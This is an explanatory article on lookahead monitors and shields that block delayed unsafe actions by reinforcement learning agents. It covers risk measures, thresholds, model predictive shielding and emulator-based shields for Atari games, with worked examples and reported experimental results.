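# Lookahead search as a monitor for delayed unsafe actions by reinforcement learning agents

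## What is a lookahead monitor, and what makes an unsafe action delayed?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers have applied the method to games, manufacturing, finance, healthcare and self-driving cars. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the method does not guarantee safety. An agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and even a trained agent that always takes the action it rates highest may rate a harmful one highest.

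A lookahead monitor is a separate system that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. It examines what could happen over the next several steps and estimates how dangerous those outcomes are. It can then warn a person, block the action or substitute another. Researchers call a monitor that can block or substitute actions a shield. The monitor looks ahead to catch delayed unsafe actions, which cause no violation when the agent takes them but lead to one, or make one likely, several steps later.

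### States, actions and policies

Most work in this field describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, which might include a robot's position and speed. The agent takes an action *a*, and the process assigns a probability *T(s, a, s′)* to each state *s′* that could come next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence *s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁* and so on. A rollout is a simulated trajectory that starts from the present state.

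An engineer has to decide which states count as unsafe, and can often list them without much trouble. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the examples of a robot colliding with an object, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. The states that lead up to these are much harder to list. For example, the speed and distance at which a crash becomes inevitable depend on how the system moves, which the engineer can learn about through simulation.

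### The conveyor belt

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot's only rule is that it must not fall. At every move it can go left, go right, go forward or wait. At move 1 it can go right, onto a conveyor belt. At move 2 it can get off again by going left through a gap in the guard rail. If it stays on, rails run along both sides from then on, and no action can stop it from falling off the end at move 6.

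| Before move | Position of a robot that takes the belt and stays on | Any violation yet? | Can it still avoid the fall? | Steps ahead to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beside the belt | No | Yes | 6 |
| 2 | On the belt, at the gap | No | Yes, by going left now | 5 |
| 3 | On the belt, between rails | No | No | 4 |
| 4 | On the belt, between rails | No | No | 3 |
| 5 | On the belt, between rails | No | No | 2 |
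| 6 | At the end of the belt | No | No | 1 |

The point of no return is the last state from which some sequence of actions still avoids the harm. Here it is the state before move 2. Staying on the belt at that move is a delayed unsafe action because it breaks no rule but makes the fall certain. Stepping on at move 1 is harder to classify because the harm it leads to depends on how likely the robot is to step off again.

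The literature has several names for states past the point of no return. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state supercritical if no policy from there can guarantee that damage never occurs. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it ends in a violation. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses "dead-end" for a patient's state that is certain to lead to a bad outcome under any treatment. On the belt, where nothing happens by chance, the three definitions cover the same states. The definitions can differ when chance is involved. A machine with a 1% risk of damage under the best control is already supercritical, but a patient with a 1% chance of recovery under the best treatment is not in a dead-end.

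A doomed state can also have a high reward. Hans and colleagues built a simplified gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but also increases a "humming" that can wreck the machine. The controller can change the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.05 per step, and each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level. Any reward below −1 counts as damage. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, their equations give a reward of about 3.2, nearly three times the best policy's average. Yet even if the controller cuts fuel at every step from there, the humming climbs through 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4 to 8.9, and on the sixth step the reward drops to about −1.7. No other choice of actions delays the damage longer.

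### Why a check on the present moment comes too late

A filter that checks only the current state cannot flag any of the robot's actions before it falls. A filter that checks only the immediate result of each action also reacts too late, because it allows moves 1 to 5 and rejects move 6, when all four actions lead to the fall.

A monitor's horizon is the number of future steps it examines, and looking ahead helps only if the horizon is long enough. With a horizon of four, the monitor first detects the fall before move 3, one move after the robot's last chance to get off the belt. A horizon of five is just long enough to detect the fall when the robot is at the gap and can still get off. A horizon of six detects it while the robot is still standing beside the belt.

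The horizon needed varies widely between tasks. Thomas and colleagues note that a driver approaching a pedestrian never has to look further ahead than the time the car takes to stop. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, call a safety rule "shallow" if a safe strategy always existed at most 10 frames before the violation. In *Assault*, a player who fires too often overheats the gun, but can prevent this up to the last frame by not firing. In *Bowling*, by contrast, the throw that causes the ball to miss all the pins happens hundreds of frames before the miss.

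### Why training on reward may leave the fault in place

One might expect a well-trained agent to learn to stay off the belt by itself. In the usual set-up the agent maximises its expected return, the average over possible trajectories of

*r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1. A penalty *t* steps away therefore counts for only γᵗ of its size. At γ = 0.99, the value that Thomas and colleagues used in all their experiments, a penalty 6 steps away keeps 94% of its weight, one 100 steps away keeps 37%, and one 500 steps away keeps 0.7%.

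Discounting reduces the belt robot's penalty for a fall by only 6%, so the delay alone would not make stepping on the belt look safe. The rarity of falls matters more. Suppose the robot uses the belt as a shortcut, steps off in time on 999 trips out of 1,000, and receives a penalty of 100 for a fall. The expected penalty for stepping on is then 100 × 0.001 × 0.94, or about 0.09. If the time saved is worth 0.2, stepping on has the higher expected return, and training will reinforce it. With a delay of 500 steps, the discounted penalty for even a certain fall would be only 0.66.

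The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. Thomas and colleagues prove that a high enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe, provided that the environment is deterministic and that violations follow within a known number of steps once they become inevitable. The penalty must grow with the delay to offset discounting, by a factor of 1.06 at 6 steps and about 150 at 500. The proof also covers only optimal policies, and trained networks are rarely optimal. *Trial without Error* (2017) followed an agent that had mastered the video game Pong and found that its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The rate of such attempts fell only when the experimenters switched learning off, which suggests that the network kept forgetting to avoid these actions as it trained. Giacobbe and Kroening tested agents from five leading training methods against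 43 safety rules for Atari games. All the agents broke 24 of the rules, including the easy one about the overheating gun, and only 4 rules held for every agent. These agents had been trained for a high average score, which an agent can achieve despite many unsafe actions.

Some designers keep violations out of the reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent with separate estimates of future reward and future violations. For tasks of finite length, it recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations, so that a distant but inevitable violation counts as much as an immediate one. This addresses delay, but the violation estimate is still an average. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) argues that a low expected number of violations is not enough for a robot that must avoid obstacles at every step.

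### The parts of a monitor

Lookahead monitors are built in very different ways, but each needs a source of possible futures, a rule that labels states unsafe, a search procedure, a decision threshold and a response.

The source of futures takes a state and an action and returns what could come next. It may be an exact simulator or a world model, a network trained on data to predict the next state. The labelling rule can be as short as "the robot must not fall", or it can involve time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, so the monitor must also count the seconds. The monitor cannot detect anything that the model or the rule leaves out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision"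 but cannot ensure that a vision system has correctly identified the object ahead.

The search procedure determines which futures the monitor examines. If an agent can take any of four actions at each of six moves, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences, few enough for a computer to check them all. Larger problems have too many sequences for that, so the monitor has to be selective.

The decision threshold determines whether the monitor allows an action, given the search result. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the shield allows every action after which the agent could still complete the horizon safely with at least a set probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within a small margin of the safest one. This kind of threshold applies afresh at every step, so risks can add up. *Shields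 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an action that carries a 10% chance of disaster each time, under a limit of 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action every time, because the agent could always behave perfectly from then on. An agent that takes it four times in a row has a 1 − 0.9⁴ chance of disaster, or about 34%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both hold every agent to a limit on total risk and leave alone every agent that already respects the limit. In their counterexample, the agent enters one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a fatal action and a harmless one, and the permitted risk is one half. An agent that chooses the fatal action in only one of the states stays within the limit. But a shield observes only the state the agent enters, so it cannot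 determine whether the agent would also have chosen the fatal action in the other state and so exceeded the limit.

The response is what happens after a bad verdict. A fallback policy may take over, for example by braking or landing a drone. Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. At the gap in the rail, a preemptive shield would offer the robot only "left", while a post-posed shield would let the robot propose an action such as "wait" and execute "left" instead. If the agent submits a ranked list, the post-posed shield can take the first safe action on it.

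A preemptive shield leaves the final choice with the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-posed shield works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. When it replaces an action during training, though, the reward comes from the substitute rather than from the action the agent proposed. The trainer can punish the rejected action or give it the substitute's reward, and Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) supports this conclusion with experiments on the game Snake. In most runs, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than agents trained without one.

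### Searching for harm and searching for reward

Some agents also search possible futures. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, examines many continuations before each move to find one that wins. A lookahead monitor may use the same algorithm, but it searches for violations and ignores the agent's reward. In the shortcut example, an agent that searched more deeply for reward would only confirm that 0.2 is more than 0.09. A monitor would report a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall, and the threshold would determine whether that is acceptable.

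The separation also has practical advantages. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues leave rewards out of their safety model because the safety calculation does not need them. The model for a drone's shield can likewise omit the drone's destination, which makes it much smaller. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function of the history and the agent's proposed choice, so that the same shield can be used with any policy.

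### From shields built in advance to shields that look ahead

Shields came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in 2017. Their shield does all its planning before the agent starts. A designer supplies a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm turns these into a game in which the environment always responds in the worst way for the agent, and computes the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent inside that set. One way to find the set is to work backwards from the harm. On the conveyor belt, this would start from the fall, mark the states before moves 6, 5, 4 and 3 as lost, and stop at the gap, where "left" leads out. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre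 water tank whose valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this one tank has 602 states.

The work of covering every state in advance grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state and the action, so later designs look ahead at run time from the agent's current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) predicts the state that the agent's next action would produce and simulates whether a backup policy could reach safety from there. If it could not, the backup policy takes over at once. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) uses the time between two decisions, such as a service robot's trip down a corridor, to calculate the risk of each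 action at the next junction. Giacobbe and Kroening ran the game emulator a few steps forward instead of writing a model. The backup-policy check can still guarantee safety forever, because it allows an action only if the backup policy could then reach a state from which it stays safe indefinitely. A search that only checks for harm within its horizon cannot guarantee this. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues warn that an agent with a finite horizon can still reach a state where every action is dangerous, and that the calculation may not finish in time, so their method suits only agents that can wait.

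## Which future should the monitor check?

A monitor can simulate the action an agent proposes, but the outcome also depends on the actions that follow. The designer therefore has to decide which later actions the monitor should simulate. They could be the ones the agent would probably choose, the safest ones available or the most dangerous ones. These choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same action.

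### Three measures of risk

Let *P(s, a, π)* be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *H* steps if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and policy π chooses every action after that. The horizon *H* includes the step on which the agent takes *a*.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy risk | *P(s, a, π)*, where π is the agent's own policy | Will harm follow if the agent carries on as it is? |
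| Lowest risk | The minimum of *P(s, a, π′)* over all policies π′ | Can the agent still avoid harm? |
| Highest risk | The maximum of *P(s, a, π′)* over all policies π′ | Could harm follow if every later choice is a bad one? |

The lowest risk measures how avoidable the harm is. If nothing happens by chance, it is 0 when some sequence of actions avoids the harm and 1 when none does. If chance plays a part, it can also fall between 0 and 1, and the designer has to decide what level is acceptable. Policy risk is always at least the lowest risk and at most the highest.

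A monitor with an exact model can calculate all three by working backwards from the horizon. Let *Rₖ(s)* be the risk in state *s* with *k* steps left. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe, and 0 if *s* is safe and no steps are left. In every other case the monitor first calculates a risk for each action,

*Rₖ(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · Rₖ₋₁(s′)*

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. It then combines the risks of the actions into *Rₖ(s)*. For policy risk it takes their average, weighted by how often the agent would choose each action. For the lowest risk it takes the smallest value, and for the highest risk the largest. The three calculations are otherwise identical.

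Suppose that when the robot on the conveyor belt reaches the gap, it would step off at move 2 with probability 0.7. With five moves left, stepping off has a risk of 0 and staying on has a risk of 1. The policy risk of stepping on at move 1 is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. The lowest risk of stepping on is 0 and the highest is 1.

| Action | Moves examined | Policy risk | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
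|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step on at move 1 | 1 to 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Step on at move 1 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get off at move 2 | 2 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on at move 2 | 2 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay on at move 2 | 2 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show why an avoidability check at the gap needs a horizon of five. With a horizon of four, staying on the belt has a lowest risk of 0, so the monitor allows it. A monitor that uses policy risk to keep the robot off the belt altogether needs a horizon of six.

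An avoidability check generally needs a horizon at least as long as the delay between the last chance to escape and the harm. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, assume that some finite horizon is long enough to expose every unsafe action. In one of their examples, a submarine that fails to surface will run out of oxygen within a known time. If the delay is unknown, they suggest lengthening the horizon until the agent is as safe as required.

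When outcomes depend on chance, a very long horizon can make all actions look equally bad. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that the probability of a violation in the long run is often 1, whatever the agent does. They limited their shield to 10 steps for this reason and because errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

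### What each measure leaves out

The lowest risk of stepping on the belt is 0, which assumes the robot then gets off. Without intervention, it stays on in 30% of cases. A shield that checks every move can prevent this by forcing the robot left at the gap, but a monitor that only sends warnings can't. If it used the lowest risk, it would give no warning at move 1, and at move 2 a person would have only one move to react. Jansen and colleagues, whose shield uses the lowest risk, acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability.

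Policy risk suits a warning system because it measures the risk if nobody intervenes. It is too cautious for a shield because it includes falls that the shield would later prevent. With a limit of 0.1, the monitor would block the robot from stepping on the belt, and the robot would lose its shortcut even though a single correction at the gap would remove the whole risk. Policy risk also depends on the agent's policy, so an estimate can become outdated as training changes that policy.

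Using the highest risk requires no assumptions about the agent and no later intervention, but it rules out most useful behaviour. With a horizon of seven moves, even waiting beside the belt has a highest risk of 1, because the robot could step onto the belt at move 2 and fall at move 7.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows how the measures differ when chance is involved. An agent passes through three stages. It can take or avoid a 10% risk of disaster at each of the first two, but it cannot avoid a 10% risk at the third. Its total risk is 10% at best and 27.1% at worst. Suppose the limit is 20% and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risk. Its total risk is then 14.5% if it avoids the second risk and about 23% if it takes it. An "optimistic" shield uses the lower figure and allows the coin toss, while a "pessimistic" shield uses the higher figure and blocks it.

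In experiments by Heck and colleagues, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as a classical shield, which blocks every action that leaves any unavoidable chance of disaster. How restrictive this is depends on the agent. In a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, the classical shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent trained purely for reward. In a drone-delivery task, it allowed 98.7% of the actions of an agent trained to be cautious.

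### Absolute and relative thresholds

Once the monitor has calculated a risk for each action, it needs a rule for deciding which actions to allow. An absolute threshold allows every action whose risk is at or below a fixed limit. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action *a* if

*δ × (lowest risk of a) ≤ (lowest risk of the safest action)*

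where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest action or actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5 it allows any action with up to twice the risk of the safest one.

The table below shows the result of both rules in a state with three possible actions. The last column shows the result of Brorholt and colleagues' rule, which combines the two.

| Risks of the three actions | Absolute limit of 0.1 | Relative, δ = 0.5 | Limit of 0.1, otherwise within 0.05 of the safest |
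|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01 and 0.3 | Allows 0 and 0.01 | Allows 0 only | Allows 0 and 0.01 |
| 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3 | Allows 0.02 and 0.03 | Allows 0.02 and 0.03 | Allows 0.02 and 0.03 |
| 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | Allows nothing | Allows 0.2 and 0.3 | Allows 0.2 only |

When every action is risky, an absolute threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action. Jansen and colleagues call this a deadlock, and it is their main reason for preferring a relative threshold, which always allows at least the safest action. But if one action carries no risk, the relative threshold blocks every action that carries any, because the threshold is a multiple of the lowest risk, which is zero. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, a completely safe policy always existed, so the relative shield blocked every risky choice for any δ above zero.

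A relative threshold also does not limit the total risk. In the three-stage example, each optional gamble raises the lowest risk from 10% to 19%. That is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both gambles, which brings the total risk to 27.1%, above the 20% limit. Heck and colleagues also tested a version that allows a fixed amount above the lowest risk instead of a multiple of it. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, this version allowed everything that a reward-seeking agent did, and the agent's risk of failure stayed at 47.9%.

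A shield can control the total risk by dividing the limit among the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within a limit ε if the risks allowed at the individual steps add up to no more than ε and the shield's fallback policy meets the limit from the start. With a limit of 10% over four steps, an equal division allows 2.5% per step, so the shield would block any action with a 10% chance of disaster.

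Equal division is usually stricter than necessary, because many steps use little of their allowance. Goodall and Belardinelli instead keep a running total and subtract only the risk of a violation on the immediate step. They warn that subtracting the full risk of each action would count future risk twice, since the monitor will assess the same future again at the next step. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guarantees a limit on the total risk, if the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. It divides the allowance among the possible next states, which gives the agent a more complicated set of choices. Goodall and Belardinelli's method earned a higher return than this one on each of four small tasks, and both met the safety limit to within measurement error.

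### Checking an escape that the monitor can enforce

An avoidability check shows that some escape exists, but a shield needs a specific escape it can carry out, which the fallback policy provides. Goodall and Belardinelli's monitor therefore calculates a fourth quantity, *P(s, a, π_f)*, the risk if the agent takes the proposed action and the fallback policy π_f chooses every action after that.

On the belt, a suitable fallback policy is to go left whenever there is a way out. Under this policy, stepping on at move 1 has a risk of 0, and staying on at move 2 has a risk of 1. The calculation leaves out the 30% chance that the robot would stay on without intervention, because the shield can prevent that. It also counts only escapes that the fallback policy can perform.

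Goodall and Belardinelli contrast this with Recovery RL, an earlier method that also has a separate policy for getting out of danger, but estimates risk under the combined behaviour of the agent and that recovery policy. They argue that this leads to unnecessary interventions, because it can reject actions from which the recovery policy alone could have kept the system safe. In their own method, the fallback policy learns alongside the agent, and the monitor can allow more actions as the fallback policy improves. On the Atari game *Seaquest*, their method scored higher than approximate model-based shielding, which also uses a learned model, while keeping violations low. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the result doesn't show how much checking the fallback policy contributed.

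### Model predictive shielding

The check on the fallback policy covers a limited number of steps, so it could miss harm that comes later. Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, solves this problem. It requires the fallback policy to reach a safe resting state within *N* simulated steps after the proposed action, without a violation on the way. This state could be standing still for a walking robot or hovering for a quadcopter.

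A state is recoverable if the fallback policy passes this test from it. A short induction shows that the system stays safe, because each recoverable state leads to another. If the monitor allows the agent's action, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback policy takes one step along a route that already leads to safety, so the next state is also recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore enters only recoverable states, even though each check covers only *N* steps.

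If the horizon is too short, this monitor rejects safe actions, whereas an avoidability check allows dangerous ones. For the same reason, the monitor can safely reject an action if the calculation runs out of time. It can also work with a shorter horizon. Suppose that the robot's safe resting state is the floor beside the belt. When the robot proposes to step on, the monitor simulates that move and one move of the fallback policy, which brings the robot back to the floor. When the robot proposes to stay on at the gap, the fallback policy cannot reach the floor, so the monitor rejects the action without simulating the fall. Two moves are enough here, whereas the avoidability check needed five.

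The guarantee holds only if the designer knows exactly how the system moves, nothing happens by chance, and the sensors report the positions of obstacles accurately. The system must also start in a safe resting state, and the designer needs a controller that can keep it there. Some problems have no such state. In Pac-Man, for example, standing still is not safe for long because the ghosts keep moving. Jansen and colleagues found that their 10-step shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because 10 steps were too few to keep it from being surrounded.

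The fallback policy does not have to be reliable, because the monitor simulates it before depending on it. Bastani trained one by reinforcement learning. If such a policy is poor, the monitor rejects more of the agent's actions, but the system stays safe.

Bastani tested this with a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of vertical. One part of the fallback policy brought the cart and pole back towards rest, and the other held them there. Without the first part, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the region around a resting state. With both parts and a horizon of 100 steps, it travelled further, though not as far as an unshielded agent.

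The shield helped when conditions changed after training. Bastani trained the agent on runs of 200 steps and then let it run for 1,000. The unshielded agent spent almost all of its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one was safe 100% of the time. The proof does not guarantee this observed result, because the method for holding an unstable object such as a pole requires polynomial equations of motion, and the cart's equations had to be approximated to fit.

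Later work relaxes the assumption that nothing happens by chance. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a model of how the system moves and estimates the uncertainty in that model, so it can check that the fallback policy would succeed with high probability, though not with certainty. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the planner in this line of work still needs a description of the safe states.

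### Planning a better recovery

A fallback policy that only aims for safety can prevent an agent from finishing its task. If a robot heads towards an obstacle, the fallback policy brakes. The robot then tries the same route, and the policy brakes again. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the same test for rejecting an action but choose the replacement with a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that is safe and makes progress, such as a path around the obstacle.

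The planner looks *n* steps ahead and tries to maximise

*r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)*

where *Q* is the agent's own estimate of the return it can earn after the plan ends. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by the original fallback policy. The system carries out the first action of the plan and then repeats the whole procedure. If the planner finds no plan, the original fallback policy takes over. The planner's horizon therefore affects only how well the agent performs, because the recoverability test is what keeps it safe. Planning also does not make any more states recoverable. It finds better routes through the ones that the original fallback policy can already handle.

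During training, the agent receives a large penalty for each rejected action and also learns from the reward that the planner's replacement action earns. Banerjee and colleagues compared the method with ordinary model predictive shielding on 13 simulated tasks. In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the trained agents needed an average of about 21 interventions per episode with the planner and 90 without it, a reduction of 76%. In the other five tasks, neither version needed any.

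The difference was greatest in a task where the agent had to pass through openings in two thick, rotating walls to reach a goal. For one type of robot, interventions fell from 240 to 24 per episode, and the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The ordinary fallback policy kept pushing this robot back out of the first opening, so the robot rarely learned what lay beyond it. Planning helped less in a task where a two-wheeled robot had to avoid several moving obstacles. Interventions fell from 145 to 105, and the return rose from 6.3 to 7.4.

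Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the return lost through imperfect recovery shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ as the planning horizon *n* grows. This guarantee is weak for short plans. At γ = 0.99, a horizon of five reduces the bound by only about 5%. The bound also grows with the error in *Q*, so a short plan depends heavily on how well the agent estimates the return after the plan ends. Early in training, when these estimates were poor, some agents got through the first wall and then stalled at the second.

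Finding longer plans takes much more computation. The planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures and searches mostly the promising branches. With a horizon of five and 10 candidate actions at each state it expanded, planning took about 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised code. The amount of search needed to explore the deepest level grew roughly exponentially as the horizon increased from two to nine. In the task with two thick walls, performance was much worse with a horizon of one than with five. The agent learned faster with a horizon of nine than with five, but eventually reached the same performance with either.

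## How does search work when an exact simulator is available?

A lookahead monitor is easiest to build when it has an exact simulator, which produces the same next state as the real environment would. For agents that play computer games, the game program is both the environment and an exact simulator. The monitor can save the game, play out several futures, and load the saved game before letting the agent act.

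### Searching with a game emulator

In 2021 Giacobbe and Kroening built such a monitor for the Atari 2600 console. They ran the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. The full state of a game fits into 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers, and a player has at most 18 actions. The rules of each game are embedded in machine code, which made it hard to write the kind of model that earlier shields needed.

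They called the monitor a bounded-prescience shield, because its predictions are perfect for *H* steps and stop there. Before every action it works as follows:

1. It saves the state of the emulator.
2. It simulates the agent's preferred action and then follows the agent's own policy for the rest of the *H* steps.
3. If this path contains no unsafe state, it restores the saved state and lets the agent act.
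4. If the path contains a violation, it rolls the emulator back and tries other ways of continuing after the same action. One safe continuation is enough to allow the action.
5. If every continuation ends in a violation, it rejects the action and tests the agent's next choice in the same way.
6. If no action has a safe continuation, it lets the agent carry out its original choice.

The shield also stores the unsafe paths it finds, so that it does not have to explore them again at the next step.

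Suppose the robot at the gap in the conveyor belt's rail ranks waiting first, going forward second, and going left third. With a horizon of five, the shield simulates waiting followed by four more moves and finds that the robot falls. It has to test all 4⁴, or 256, continuations before it can reject waiting, and another 256 before it can reject going forward. The first path that begins with "left" is safe, so the search ends after 513 of the 1,024 possible paths. If the robot had ranked going left first, the search would have ended after one path.

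The paper's definitions and algorithm require an action to have at least one safe continuation, so the shield checks whether the agent can still stay safe after taking it. The introduction gives a stricter rule, under which all continuations must be safe.

### Rules that the agents broke

Giacobbe and Kroening wrote their 43 safety rules by hand. The emulator provides only the score, the number of lives and the picture on the screen, so they had to detect violations from these. The life counter is enough for a rule against losing a life. In *Boxing*, the program adds up the points lost and records a knockout at 100. In *Assault*, it checks the colour of particular pixels to detect an overheated gun. Rules based on pixels took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

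The agents were deterministic, and so are the games once they have started. The experimenters varied only the start, by taking no action for a different number of frames at the beginning of each of 30 runs. A single run from each start therefore shows what the agent will do from there, without sampling error.

Seven agents were tested on each rule, giving 301 combinations of agent and rule. In 72 of these (24%), the agent kept the rule in all 30 runs. In most combinations, the agent kept the rule in nearly every run or almost none. The training methods all date from 2018 or earlier, so these counts apply to agents of that period.

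### What five steps of search changed

Giacobbe and Kroening then added a shield with a horizon of five to two of the agents. One was trained with DQN, an early method for training neural networks to play Atari games, and the other with IQN, a later method whose agent had the most safe runs in the first test. They did not train either agent further.

Both agents now obeyed all the shallow rules, which are those whose violations result from actions within the last 10 frames. For example, a player in *Double Dunk* can always avoid stepping off the court by turning back a few frames earlier. A horizon of three was enough for these rules. The shield also prevented the remaining violations of some harder rules that an agent had already obeyed in most runs.

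The shield did not improve safety for many rules. The DQN agent had no safe run with or without the shield for 26 of the 43 rules, and the IQN agent had none for 21. Giacobbe and Kroening also published a shorter version of the study with 42 rules and six agents, in which the number of rules that no agent kept fell only from 24 to 22 with the shield.

These figures may understate the benefit, because a run counts as safe only if it contains no violations. If a shield halved the number of lives an agent lost but the agent still lost at least one in every run, the share of safe runs would stay at 0%.

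Shielded agents scored only slightly more points on average than unshielded ones. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest that this explains the violations, because an agent that trains on the score gains little by avoiding them.

### Harm that begins hundreds of frames earlier

A search with a short horizon can miss the action that causes a violation. In *Bowling*, one rule forbids missing all the pins, and the throw that breaks it comes hundreds of frames before the miss. A five-step search at the moment of the throw covers only the ball rolling down the lane. By the time the miss is within the horizon, the throw is long past, so the shield finds no safe path and does not restrict the agent's action. In practice, the agents did not need help with this rule. Giacobbe and Kroening list it among four that even agents acting at random usually keep, and all the trained agents kept it.

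As the horizon grows, the search soon needs too much computation. The table shows the largest number of paths the shield might have to simulate for one decision.

| Actions available | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18⁵ = 1,889,568 | 18¹⁰ ≈ 3.57 trillion |
| 6 | 6⁵ = 7,776 | 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million |

The row for 18 actions is an upper limit. Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a page of the emulator's documentation, notes that most games offer a smaller set by default, leaving out actions that have no effect. *Bowling* would still have too many paths to search in full with a smaller set, since a horizon of 100 frames allows more than 10¹²⁵ paths with 18 actions and more than 10⁷⁷ with 6.

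Researchers disagree about how much computation the shield adds at a horizon of five. Giacobbe and Kroening call the amount minimal, which fits an agent whose own plan is usually safe, because the shield then simulates only one path per decision. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it substantial, which fits the worst case, where the shield has to enumerate every path. The amount therefore depends on how often the agent's plan is unsafe, and it peaks in dangerous situations, when a delay may matter most.

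Even a much longer horizon may not be enough. Brorholt and colleagues, who worked without a simulator, found that the agent in one of their test environments preferred a more rewarding but less safe route at every horizon up to 75 steps.

### Using the time between decisions

Online shielding calculates the risks at an agent's next decision while the agent is still moving toward it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested it on a two-player version of *Snake*. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent does. A snake can turn only at crossings. The shield has to prevent the shielded snake from running into the other snake or its own body.

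As soon as the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield starts building a model of what could happen up to a fixed number of steps after the next crossing. Until the snake reaches the crossing, only the opponent has decisions to make. The model includes every turn the opponent could make, with probabilities supplied by the designer. The shield then calculates the lowest achievable risk of a collision for each exit from the crossing. A display colours the exits from green for low risk to red for high risk.

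If the opponent turns while the agent's snake is still in the corridor, the shield can repeat the calculation from the new position. It can reuse most of its earlier results because the probabilities have not changed. An exit with zero risk stays at zero because it is safe whatever the opponent does.

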